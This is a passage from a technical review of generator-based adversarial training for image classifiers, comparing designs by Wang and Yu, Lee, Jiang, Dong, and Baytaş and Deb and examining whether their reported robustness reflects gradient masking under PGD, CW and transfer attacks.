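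Dhillon and Pavse, in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training*, found the same imbalance on MNIST. A generator trained against a fixed classifier cut the classifier's accuracy from 98.3% to 20.4%, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Generators trained jointly with the classifier cut accuracy only to about 97%. Updating the generator more often did not help, nor did using different learning rates for the two networks. The jointly trained classifiers were mostly less accurate under FGSM than one trained on FGSM examples, so classifier robustness alone does not explain the generators' failure.

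Two networks with opposite goals can also chase each other without settling. To counter this, Wang and Yu add a gradient penalty to the classifier's loss:

$$F(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\big\rVert^2$$

The added term is large when a small change to the generator would raise the loss steeply. It discourages classifier updates that the generator could quickly undo.

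A game with two numbers shows the effect. Let F = θφ, where one player changes θ to lower F and the other changes φ to raise it. The balance point is θ = φ = 0, but if the players take turns with small gradient steps, they circle it indefinitely. The gradient with respect to φ is θ, so the penalty is γθ²/2. This penalty pulls θ toward zero at every turn, so they spiral inward. Real networks are far more complicated, and Wang and Yu set γ to only 0.01. They penalize only the classifier because that was enough to steady training in their experiments.

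The whole loop is short:

```
for each mini-batch of pictures x with labels y:

    repeat 5 times:
        x_adv = x + eps * G(x)
        take one gradient step on G's weights to raise loss(x_adv, y)

    x_adv = x + eps * G(x)
    F = loss(x, y) + lambda * loss(x_adv, y)
    v = gradient of F with respect to G's weights
    take one gradient step on the classifier's weights
        to lower F + (gamma / 2) * |v|^2
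```

Like GradAlign's penalty, this one requires a second derivative. Wang and Yu approximate it by comparing the classifier's gradient at the current generator with its gradient after moving φ very slightly along v.

Each round of this loop needs eight pairs of forward and backward passes through the classifier, plus the passes through the generator itself. Five pairs are for the five generator steps. The other three are for the classifier update, which needs one pair each for the original pictures, the altered pictures and the slightly moved generator. Ten-step PGD training needs 11 pairs, and N-FGSM needs two. On MNIST, the generator takes 25 steps, so the loop needs more computation than ten-step PGD. A trained generator produces attacks quickly, but training loses that speed because it has to keep updating the generator.

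Joint training of an attack network and a classifier predates Wang and Yu's work, although they write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study it. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) had already alternated between training the two, although each network had its own loss. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) had also proposed a minimax defence in which an attack network tries to raise the classifier's average loss. Wang and Yu's contribution is better described as a simple, stable form of this existing idea.

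### What the generator receives

Three other designs change the generator's input or its goal. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaces a hand-written search rule such as PGD with a learned generator. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) trains the generator to make more varied changes to the picture. The generator in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) takes neither the picture nor its gradient as input.

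| Design | Generator's input | Generator's output | What the generator maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Gradient of the correct label's probability | One change per picture | Fall in that probability, less a penalty on the size of the change |
| Wang and Yu | Picture (they also tried noise and labels) | One change per picture | Classifier's loss |
| Jiang and colleagues | Picture, with or without the loss gradient | One change per picture, in one or two steps | Classifier's loss |
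| Jang and colleagues | Picture, loss gradient and noise | A change built up over several passes | Strength of the attack, plus a term for diversity |
| Dong and colleagues, explicit version | Picture | A probability distribution of changes | Average loss plus entropy |
| Dong and colleagues, implicit version | Picture and noise | One random change per draw | Average loss plus a lower bound on entropy |
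| Baytaş and Deb | Noise | One random change per draw | Distance between the features of original and altered pictures |

A generator's input determines how closely its changes can fit the picture. Wang and Yu tested several generators against the same undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had 91.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A large generator that received the picture cut accuracy to 6.1%, and a smaller one cut it to 31.1%. One that received only random noise cut it to 45.3%. PGD, which runs a new search for each picture, cut accuracy to 1.3%, lower than any of the generators did.

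A generator that received only the correct label cut accuracy to 11.2%. After training, it could output only ten different changes, one for each class, but it was a stronger attack than the small generator that received the image without the label and had to infer the class. When Wang and Yu trained a classifier jointly with each type of generator, the classifiers were about equally robust. The choice of input may therefore matter less in joint training than these attack results suggest.

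Jiang and colleagues built generators with and without gradients as input. Their simplest version, the naive attacker, receives only the picture, as in Wang and Yu's main design. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the loss. A third version passes the altered picture and its new gradient through the same network again:

$$\delta^{(0)}=g_\phi\big(x,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),\qquad \delta=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{(0)}+g_\phi\big(x+\delta^{(0)},\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^{(0)},y)\big)\Big)$$

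This resembles two steps of PGD, except that the network learns how to use each gradient instead of taking its sign. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training the generator means passing gradients back through every step, which soon requires a lot of computation.

A network shared across pictures might help because harmful changes to different pictures may have a common structure. There is also a reason to want a stronger inner search for adversarial examples. If the search returns a weak example, the update that lowers the loss on that example may raise the loss on the worst one, and training can then cycle without converging.

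A generator that takes gradients as input depends more on the classifier, because each classifier update changes the generator's input as well as its training loss. This happens in Lee and colleagues' design and in Jiang and colleagues' two gradient versions. Wang and Yu cite this dependence as a complication of Lee and colleagues' method, and left gradients out of their generator's input.

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) points out that a generator that maps a picture to a change in one pass is still a single-step attack, and always gives the same change for a given picture. Jang and colleagues addressed both problems with a generator that, according to Baytaş and Deb, receives noise along with the picture and gradient, and works recursively to build up a strong change. An extra loss term encourages varied changes. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*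 argues that convolutional generators like these have so many parameters that joint training becomes difficult. It instead uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step of the search to the next.

### What the generator maximizes

Most of these generators maximize the classifier's cross-entropy loss, but Lee and colleagues' generator lowers the probability of the correct label directly. It minimizes

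$$p_y\big(x+G(\Delta)\big)+c\,\lVert G(\Delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where p_y is that probability and Δ is its gradient at the original picture. The two losses have the same goal but weight the pictures differently. Because cross-entropy is −log p_y, the gradient of p_y has p_y times the size of the cross-entropy gradient. A picture whose correct label is down to 1% therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would under cross-entropy. This shifts the generator's effort toward pictures that the classifier still gets right.

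The weight c replaces a fixed limit on the size of the change. If c is too low, the changes become very large, and if it is too high, the generator outputs no change. Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that the size can vary, because some pictures need a larger change than others to fool the classifier. With one generator step for each classifier step, training took three to four times as long as FGSM training.

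Dong and colleagues train the classifier on a distribution of harmful changes instead of one change per picture. In their adversarial distributional training, the inner problem is to find a distribution p over the permitted changes:

$$\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p(\delta_i)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta_i\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big\},\qquad H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta_i\sim p}\big[\log p(\delta_i)\big]$$

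H is the entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. Without it, the best distribution would put all its weight on the most damaging change, because an average loss cannot exceed the maximum. The method would then be ordinary adversarial training. The entropy term favors distributions that also cover other changes, and λ sets the trade-off between spread and loss.

The distribution that maximizes the expression in braces has a density proportional to exp(L/λ), so it gives more weight to larger losses, especially when λ is small. In the earlier example with one number, about 64% of draws from this distribution would cause an error at λ = 1, compared with 26% of draws spread evenly over the range. At λ = 0.01, the value Dong and colleagues use in most of their experiments, almost every draw would land close to the maximum at δ = 1.

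For a real picture, no program can compute this ideal distribution directly. Dong and colleagues approximate it with

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

where each pixel value has its own centre μ and spread σ, and r is random noise from a normal distribution. Their first version has no generator. It searches for μ and σ afresh for every picture, with seven gradient steps and five random draws per step, which costs about five times as much as seven-step PGD.

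In the explicit generator version, a network takes the picture and outputs μ and σ, and training needs only one draw per picture. In the implicit version, the network takes the picture and random noise and outputs a change to the picture directly. This allows more complicated distributions, but their entropy can no longer be calculated, so training maximizes a lower bound on it instead. The search without a generator usually gave slightly more robust classifiers. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because a generator of limited size cannot learn a suitable distribution for every picture.

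In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021), the generator instead learns to produce noise that makes the classifier more robust to several types of attack. Most methods defend against only one.

Baytaş and Deb's generator does not use the classifier's label loss at all. It receives 640 random numbers and turns them into a change the size of a picture. They argue that a generator which sees the picture may settle on one subtle change around it, especially if it trains on cross-entropy. Their generator instead tries to move the pictures' features, the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final layer. It maximizes the optimal-transport distance between the features of the original and altered pictures in a mini-batch:

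$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_{ij}\,\big\lVert h(x_i)-h(x_j^{\text{adv}})\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here h(x) is the list of features for x, and n is the number of pictures in the batch. The plan T matches the originals to the altered pictures, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of weight moved from original i to altered picture j. The distance is the minimum transport cost over all plans. For each batch, the program updates the generator once to raise this distance, then updates the classifier to lower the sum of the distance and the cross-entropy loss on newly altered pictures.

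The distance doesn't reliably measure whether an attack succeeds, because the plan may match any original to any altered picture. Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog, and the attack gives each the other's features. The classifier would get both labels wrong, but the distance would be zero, because the plan that minimizes it matches the original cat to the altered dog and vice versa. The generator would receive no reward for these errors.

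Baytaş and Deb also reject the tanh layer. They found that it pushed most of the changes to the edge of the budget, which made them less varied, and that its flat ends made training numerically unstable. Instead, they clip any value beyond the budget. Clipping allows intermediate values but still has flat regions. Once a value passes the limit, adjusting it slightly doesn't affect the altered picture, so its gradient is zero.

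Baytaş and Deb's method uses the distance from feature scattering, a defence whose gradient masking Naseer and colleagues traced to strong label smoothing. Baytaş and Deb also train their classifier with strong label smoothing (a factor of 0.5), so if it resists PGD, the generator may not be the reason.

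## Why might a generator prevent masking, and why might it not?

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss at the original picture and steps to the edge of the perturbation budget without measuring the loss there. A generator is trained on the loss at the altered picture, so training penalizes changes that lower that loss.

In the earlier one-number example, FGSM always moves the wrong way. But if a generator currently outputs δ = 0.1, its gradient is computed at that point, where the slope is −0.2 + 6 × 0.1 = +0.4, so the next update moves it toward the damage at δ = 1. A generator may even benefit from a misleading slope. Jiang and colleagues' gradient attacker receives the gradient at the original picture as an input but doesn't have to follow it, and it can learn to move against that gradient if doing so raised the loss during training.

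Some evidence for this advantage comes from MNIST experiments in Hamm and Mehra's *Machine vs Machine*. They trained a digit classifier for 80 rounds, each on FGSM examples computed on the latest version. With a perturbation budget of a tenth of the brightness range, new FGSM examples then caused 13.1% error, while a small attack network trained against the finished classifier caused 100%. Another classifier, trained with a penalty on steep gradients and tested at half that budget, had 2.5% error under FGSM and 49.8% under an attack network. The gradients were therefore good enough to train a generator, even though a single step along them mostly failed. However, the comparison did not include PGD, which might have done just as well.

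### Memory, variety and fixed generators

A generator can be harder to mislead because its weights carry over from earlier pictures and earlier versions of the classifier. Suppose the generator in the one-number example had reached δ = 0.5 while the slope at the original input, δ = 0, still pointed toward the damage. To mislead it, the classifier would then have to change the loss around δ = 0.5 as well as reverse the slope at δ = 0.

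The same memory can preserve a mistake. A generator that has settled at δ = −1 stays there because the slope at that point is −0.2. PGD with a random start would end up elsewhere about half the time.

A generator also retains what it learned about attacking, even if its old examples are not kept in the training data. This matters because classifiers can lose their robustness to old examples when trained on new ones. After the first round of Hamm and Mehra's experiment, the classifier misclassified only 1.1% of the first set of FGSM examples. After a second round, on new examples, it misclassified 90.4% of the first set. If a generator switches to a new kind of change, the classifier may become vulnerable to the old kind again.

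More varied examples could make masking harder, since the classifier would have to make many different changes harmless at once. Baytaş and Deb tested how varied their generator's output was by producing 100 changes for each CIFAR-10 test picture at 174 points during training. The average distance between the features of the original and altered pictures fell as training went on, but the spread of the distances stayed about the same, so the generator had not collapsed to a single output. The 100 changes could all have been mild, though, so this measurement doesn't show whether any came close to the worst permitted change.

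The classifier cannot weaken a fixed generator, just as it cannot weaken the fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training. But it may learn to resist that generator's examples and few others. The classifier with 1.1% error on the first FGSM examples had 81.6% error on new ones that Hamm and Mehra computed against it.

Wang and Yu found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on fixed adversarial examples from an undefended network had 11.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 44.3% for one trained with a generator that kept learning. They credit the difference to the changing adversary. A generator therefore seems to need regular updates, but it learns from gradients that the classifier can influence.

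### How masked gradients reach the generator

As in Wang and Yu's design, the chain rule gives picture i's contribution to the generator's update as εJᵢᵀgᵢ, where gᵢ is the classifier's input gradient at the altered picture and Jᵢ again holds the derivatives of the generator's output with respect to its weights. The update depends on the classifier only through gᵢ. If gᵢ is exactly zero, as it was for many inputs to the ballot networks, picture i contributes nothing. If gᵢ points away from damaging changes, picture i moves the generator's weights in the wrong direction. Computing the gradient at the altered picture helps only if it is more informative there than at the original picture.

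The generator can also weaken its own gradients. If its last layer is a tanh, Jᵢ contains the slope of the tanh, which is 0.79 at an input of 0.5 and 0.01 at an input of 3. Once a pixel's change is close to the edge of the budget, even a large gᵢ has little effect on that change. If training pushes the change to the wrong edge, the generator may take a long time to reverse it.

Sharing one set of weights gives the generator an advantage that separate PGD searches lack. If the program takes a gradient step of size s on the summed loss, the change to picture j moves by approximately

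$$\Delta\delta_j \approx s\,\varepsilon^2\sum_i J_j J_i^{\top} g_i$$

The product JⱼJᵢᵀ measures how much an update for picture i also affects the output for picture j. Even if gⱼ is zero or misleading, updates for other pictures can still change δⱼ. This helps when different pictures are vulnerable to similar changes. Wang and Yu's label-only generator fooled an undefended network on most pictures with only ten different changes, so many pictures can share a vulnerability, at least before adversarial training.

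### One change shared by two inputs

A generator with a single weight φ can show both outcomes. The weight starts at 0, and the generator applies the change δ = φ to two inputs. The first input has the loss from the one-number example, with a slope of −0.2 at δ = 0 and a hidden loss of 2.9 at δ = 1. The second has a loss of 0.6 + 0.5δ.

The first input's slope of −0.2 and the second's of +0.5 add up to +0.3, so φ moves right even though the first input's own gradient points left. To the right of zero the first loss curves upward, which makes the sum steeper, and φ continues to 1. The first loss there is 2.9, and training can correct an error that FGSM would have missed.

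If the second loss is 0.6 − 0.5δ instead, the slopes add up to −0.7. The generator moves to −1, where the first loss is only 0.3, and does not find the loss of 2.9. With these two inputs, sharing leads the generator to the higher loss only if the second slope is greater than +0.2.

The result also depends on the generator's starting point. In the unfavourable case, the summed slope becomes positive once φ exceeds about 0.12, so a generator that had already learned an output of 0.2 would move to 1, where the damage occurs.

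### A generator that avoids the loss gradient

Baytaş and Deb write that their generator works "without utilizing gradient of the classifier's loss". In a narrow sense this is true, because the label loss plays no part in the generator's input or objective. But to update the generator, they pass the gradient of the feature distance back through the classifier. For altered picture j, and with the transport plan T held fixed, the two gradients are

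$$\nabla_x L = A_j^{\top} W^{\top}(p_j-q_j), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{D} = 2A_j^{\top}\sum_i T_{ij}\big(h(x_j^{\text{adv}})-h(x_i)\big)$$

Here Aⱼ holds the derivatives of the features h with respect to the pixels, and W holds the final layer's weights. The classifier's output probabilities are pⱼ, and the target probabilities are qⱼ.

Maximizing the feature distance avoids one cause of masking. When a classifier is very confident and correct, pⱼ − qⱼ can round to zero, which removes the loss gradient but not the distance gradient. Label smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues linked to masking, also acts on the loss gradient through pⱼ − qⱼ. But both gradients contain Aⱼ, so either one can mislead the generator if the features change in a jagged or misleading way around the picture.

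The classifier is also trained to reduce the feature distance, so it can directly lower its loss by making the generator's changes ineffective. When Baytaş and Deb removed this term from the classifier's loss, accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.5% to 24.6%. When they kept the term but trained the generator on cross-entropy, accuracy fell only to 52.0%. The measured robustness therefore depended much more on the classifier's loss than on the generator's unusual objective.

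### A low training loss can mean a weak generator

Every change from the generator is within the budget, so the loss it causes cannot exceed the true maximum for that picture. Averaged over the training set, this gives

$$\frac1N\sum_i L\big(\theta,x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\max_{\phi'}\frac1N\sum_i L\big(\theta,x_i+\varepsilon G_{\phi'}(x_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

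The left-hand side is the loss that training measures. The middle is the loss under the best possible weights for this generator, and the right-hand side is the worst-case loss that adversarial training is meant to reduce. A gap on the left means that the generator needs more or better training. A gap on the right means that no single generator of this design can output the worst change for every picture. The two-input example has both gaps in the unfavourable case:

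| Second loss | φ after training | Average loss found | Best average with a shared change | True worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 + 0.5δ | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 − 0.5δ | −1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Wang and Yu deliberately accepted the gap on the right. They believe an attacker with limited flexibility is closer to a transfer attacker, who does not know the classifier's parameters. Their training objective therefore gives no guarantee against a white-box attacker.

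PGD also gives only a lower bound, so a low loss under either attack could mean that the classifier is robust, that its gradients are masked, or that the attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier jointly with an attack network. At the smallest budget they tested, the classifier's error was 23.9% under an attack network trained specifically against it but 73.1% under FGSM, almost as high as the undefended classifier's 76.6%. FGSM found adversarial examples with a single gradient step, so the low error under the attack network was due to a weak attack, not masked gradients.

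Jiang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used a small generator that received only the picture. The classifier trained with it had 94.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 28.4% under FGSM and 0.01% under 20-step PGD. They report that training was very unstable when generators had no gradient information. When the generator also received the gradient, the classifier's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.0%.

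These failures fit the reason Tramèr and colleagues gave for expecting a generator to need careful tuning. Either the generator or the classifier could overpower the other, and training could then reach a degenerate minimum. If the classifier overpowers the generator, the generator's examples become harmless. They did not describe the opposite case in detail, but too strong a generator could leave the classifier unable to make progress.

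Wang and Yu gave their generator extra steps because the classifier tended to overpower it. They found that step sizes and the number of updates seemed to affect the result more than the generator's design did, so a larger generator alone may not be enough.

Wang and Yu's gradient penalty could also encourage masking. It rewards the classifier for making the generator's gradient small, and by the chain rule the classifier can do this by making gᵢ small at the generator's current outputs. Both a robust classifier and one that masks its gradients might have small gradients there. Wang and Yu point out that the penalty is zero at a true equilibrium, so it does not rule out a good solution. But it is also zero wherever the generator is stuck because its gradient is zero. The effect may be minor because they gave the penalty a small weight.

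### When a generator should help

A generator should reduce masking if its gradients are useful at the altered pictures, if the same harmful changes work on different pictures, and if it is flexible enough and trained well enough to find those changes. The classifier must also stay resistant to earlier attacks as the generator changes. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, so each needs a separate test on a saved copy of the classifier.

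| Condition | Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the altered pictures lead to damage | Run PGD from the generator's outputs, then run transfer and gradient-free attacks | The other attacks find errors that PGD misses |
| Pictures share harmful changes | Count the pictures that the generator fools but PGD from the original picture does not | There are almost none |
| The generator keeps up with the classifier | Freeze the classifier and continue training the generator, and also train a new one | The loss rises substantially |
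| The generator is flexible enough | Compare its loss after this extra training with the highest loss from separate searches on each picture | A large gap remains |
| The classifier does not forget | Attack it with saved copies of earlier generators | Old copies cause more errors than the current one |

Some of these measurements take little enough compute to repeat during training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* calls for a running measure of masking, much as validation accuracy is used to detect overfitting. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* tracked the gap between FGSM and PGD losses, and the same comparison would work with a generator in place of FGSM. A sudden widening of the gap would show that the generator's attacks had become weaker relative to PGD, but not whether masking was the cause.

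Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier with their two-step generator, then attacked it with the generator and with 100-step PGD. The classifier's accuracy was 52.7% under the generator and 52.1% under PGD, so the two attacks were about equally strong. But both relied on the classifier's gradients, so masking could have weakened them both.

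## Do generator-trained classifiers stay robust under strong attacks?

A generator-trained classifier can fail in two ways. Its gradients may make attacks less effective, so that its measured robust accuracy is too high, or the measurement may be right and the robust accuracy low, since a classifier can be easy to fool even without gradient masking. Published tests range from a single gradient step to a full run of AutoAttack, so some designs have been tested much more thoroughly than others.

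### The gap between FGSM and PGD

Wang and Yu attacked their classifiers with FGSM and with ten-step PGD, which started at a random point and used a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.05 for SVHN and 8/256 for the two CIFAR datasets. They used small networks for their main tests and repeated the CIFAR tests with a network with ten times as many filters in each layer.

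| Dataset and network | Training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | PGD, ten steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% | 2.5 |
| MNIST | Generator | 99.32% | 94.66% | 87.09% | 7.6 |
| SVHN | Generator | 96.34% | 91.51% | 37.97% | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small | Generator | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | PGD | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% | 7.8 |
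| CIFAR-10, wide | Generator | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | PGD | 66.68% | 45.54% | 38.36% | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | Generator | 80.21% | 57.21% | 30.27% | 26.9 |

With the small CIFAR-10 network, generator training beat PGD training by 3 points under PGD and by almost 16 points on unaltered pictures. With the wide network, generator training fell more than 10 points behind under PGD. The extra width raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy under PGD by 19 points and the generator-trained network's by only 5. Wang and Yu suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to classify both ordinary pictures and strong PGD examples well, which would explain why PGD training benefited more from the extra width. The small-network result is therefore poor evidence that a generator can replace PGD.

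In every pair, the gap between FGSM and PGD (last column) is at least three times as wide after generator training as after PGD training. A wide gap is one of the warning signs of masking described earlier. It may mean that the classifier has learned to weaken attacks that rely on the gradient at the original picture.

But an undefended network also has a wide gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the small undefended network kept 57.3% accuracy under FGSM and 1.3% under PGD, although nothing in its training rewarded misleading gradients. Generator training may just fail to remove some of the curvature that ordinary training produces.

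Transferred examples help to distinguish robustness from gradient masking. If masking had weakened white-box PGD, transferred examples should have lowered accuracy more. Wang and Yu computed FGSM and PGD examples on three other networks: one undefended, one PGD-trained and one generator-trained from a different random seed. On CIFAR-10, the strongest of these six attacks left the small generator-trained classifier with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 44.3% under white-box PGD. White-box PGD was also the strongest attack on every other generator-trained network they tested.

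On SVHN, however, the same comparison shows masking under FGSM. The classifier kept 91.5% accuracy on FGSM examples computed from its own gradients but only 75.3% on FGSM examples computed on a PGD-trained network. Tramèr and colleagues found the same reversal after single-step training. A single step from the original picture along the classifier's own gradient therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 16% of the pictures. PGD overcame this masking and cut accuracy to 38.0%, compared with 57.5% for the best transferred attack.

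These tests don't rule out that PGD missed adversarial examples too. Wang and Yu don't report results for attacks with more than ten steps, repeated restarts, other loss functions or gradient-free attacks. They also did not check whether accuracy falls to zero with an unlimited perturbation budget. AutoAttack appeared a year after their paper. Their 44.3% is an upper limit on the classifier's robust accuracy, and these results don't show how close it is to the true value.

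Two details make that figure harder to compare with others. The first is that Wang and Yu do not state which pixel scale their CIFAR-10 budget refers to. They rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, but for MNIST and SVHN they state that the budget refers to the usual scale from 0 to 1. If the 8/256 for CIFAR-10 applied to the wider scale, the attacks could change a pixel by only 4 brightness levels. Their undefended network's 57.3% accuracy under FGSM is suspiciously high, given that Dong and colleagues measured 12.1% and Baytaş and Deb 10.2% for undefended networks at 8/255. Differences between the networks could also explain the gap.

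The result also varied between experiments. In a separate comparison of generators, Wang and Yu trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with what appears to be the same generator design, and its accuracy under PGD was only 33.4%. They do not explain the 11-point difference.

The classifiers were mainly meant to resist transfer attacks, and they did better against these. On CIFAR-10, the small generator-trained network kept between 66.7% and 81.7% accuracy under the six transferred attacks, while the PGD-trained one kept between 55.7% and 74.2%. Much of this advantage comes from higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. The protection is also weaker when the attacker knows the training method. PGD examples made using a second generator-trained network cut the wide CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 40.3%.

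Lee and colleagues tested only single-step attacks. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and computed the attack's gradient step on either that network or an undefended one. They plotted accuracy for a range of Euclidean step lengths, and report that their classifier resisted these attacks better than one trained on FGSM examples.

That comparison cannot detect catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists attacks that take one gradient step but not those that take several. Lee and colleagues did find that accuracy fell no faster under the transferred attack than under the direct one, which is mild evidence against gradient masking. Their clearest result was higher accuracy on unaltered images. Over 50 training runs, generator training raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100, while FGSM training gained less than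 a point on either.

### Fresh generators as attackers

An attacker can also freeze a trained classifier and train a new generator against it. This shows how many errors a generator of that design can find, and so how much a classifier could still learn from such a generator. Wang and Yu report this test in an appendix, using four generator designs and two defended CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Generator-trained classifier | PGD-trained classifier |
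|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 75.30% |
| Generator given the picture, 8 filters | 74.66% | 72.74% |
| Generator given the picture, 64 filters | 53.68% | 71.26% |
| Generator given random noise | 85.91% | 74.13% |
| Generator given the correct label | 81.46% | 70.15% |
| PGD, ten steps | 44.28% | 41.16% |

The strongest generator against the PGD-trained classifier was, oddly, the one given only the label. It lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5 points, while PGD lowered it by 34. The 64-filter generator was not a weak attacker in general, since it had fooled an undefended network on most images.

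A classifier learns robustness from the errors that the attacker finds. If a classifier trained with these generators came close to the robustness of the PGD-trained network, the generators would find few errors, and training on their examples would differ little from training on ordinary pictures. PGD could still find many errors. Training with such a generator would therefore tend to stall before it reached the robustness of PGD training, even without gradient masking.

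The generator-trained classifier's results point to a different problem. A fresh 64-filter generator, apparently the same design that the classifier had trained with, removed 37 points of accuracy, so the classifier had not learned to resist the full range of changes that this design can produce. Wang and Yu do not report the classifier's accuracy on the last examples from its own training generator. That figure would show whether the generator had become too weak to fool the classifier or whether the classifier had trained on strong examples and failed to learn from them.

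The fresh generator's success is also evidence against complete gradient masking. It learned from the classifier's gradients, so following them must lead to errors from at least some points within the perturbation budget. The changes it found also worked on other networks, cutting accuracy from 89.2% to 72.2% on a second generator-trained classifier and from 90.5% to 46.4% on an undefended one.

Generators can be stronger than this against defended networks. Dong and colleagues trained new generators against a PGD-trained network and reduced its accuracy to within half a percentage point of the level under 20-step PGD. They repeated the test on the two classifiers they had trained with generators. New generators of the same kind reduced accuracy to between 52.5% and 52.9%, nearly as low as the 52.0% and 52.3% under 20-step PGD. The generators in the two papers differ in design, training and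 use of random noise, and neither paper isolates which difference matters.

Baytaş and Deb used AdvGAN, the generator with a discriminator, as a test attack. When trained against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it left the network with 85.0% accuracy, while 100-step PGD left it with 45.3%. Against their own classifier, AdvGAN left 72.4% and PGD left 48.6%. So a generator's failure to fool a classifier is very weak evidence that the classifier is robust. On CIFAR-100, an AdvGAN trained on their classifier should have been at least as strong as one trained on an undefended network, but it was slightly weaker, leaving the classifier with 54.5% accuracy rather than 52.2%.

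### More steps and another loss

If PGD works properly, extra steps should soon stop strengthening the attack. Baytaş and Deb ran it for up to 100 steps of size 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. They also used the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which is based on the difference between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit. The table compares their classifier with one trained on PGD examples.

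| Attack | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, generator | CIFAR-100, PGD | SVHN, generator | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% | 76.32% | 59.78% | 95.50% | 90.74% |
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% | 51.63% | 32.70% | 80.37% | 64.50% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 65.24% | 47.33% | 49.15% | 23.49% | 67.13% | 44.23% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% | 48.16% | 22.78% | 60.53% | 41.38% |
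| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% | 45.79% | 22.44% | 53.98% | 40.37% |
| CW, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% | 40.60% | 23.05% | 54.21% | 42.46% |
| CW, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% | 38.25% | 22.87% | 46.33% | 41.60% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 lowered the generator-trained classifier's accuracy by 17 points and the PGD-trained classifier's by 2. Changing the attack's loss lowered the generator-trained classifier's accuracy by another 21 points, while the PGD-trained classifier's rose slightly. Generator training therefore appeared 18 points better than PGD training at ten steps but was 19 points worse under the strongest attack in the table. The generator-trained classifier's accuracy was still falling between 20 and 100 steps of the CW attack, so its true robust accuracy may be even lower.

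Baytaş and Deb describe the CW attacks as limited by Euclidean distance, but they also state that every experiment allowed a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel. If the CW examples exceeded that per-pixel budget, the 27.5% result is not evidence against the classifier's robustness at that budget. The PGD-trained network's results are almost the same under both attacks, which suggests that the budgets were at least similar. This uncertainty about the CW budget does not affect the 17-point fall under PGD.

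Transfer attacks would not have exposed the problem. PGD and CW examples computed on other networks left the CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 71.1% accuracy, so the white-box attacks looked strong enough by comparison. Baytaş and Deb ran no gradient-free attack. They report that their classifier keeps much more accuracy than the PGD-trained one under 20-step PGD as the perturbation budget grows to 20/255. This is hard to count as robustness, because on about 9% of the pictures, 100 steps of the same attack found errors at 8/255 that 20 steps missed.

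The pattern is similar to that of feature scattering, which uses the same label smoothing and feature distance. The inflated accuracy therefore probably comes from how the classifier is trained, not from the generator. On SVHN, removing the feature distance from the classifier's loss cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 60.5% to 6.7%, so the generator's examples gave very little robustness by themselves. The distance penalty did more than mask gradients, though, because on CIFAR-10 it also raised accuracy under the 20-step CW attack from 21.1% to 41.2%.

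Baytaş and Deb compared their results with published figures for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, which they took as the state of the art. AutoAttack had already lowered all of these figures by more than 20 points. A classifier that doesn't mask its gradients looks mediocre next to the published figures. Baytaş and Deb describe the results of Dong and colleagues as inferior but more consistent across attacks, and that consistency was better evidence of robustness than the higher figures.

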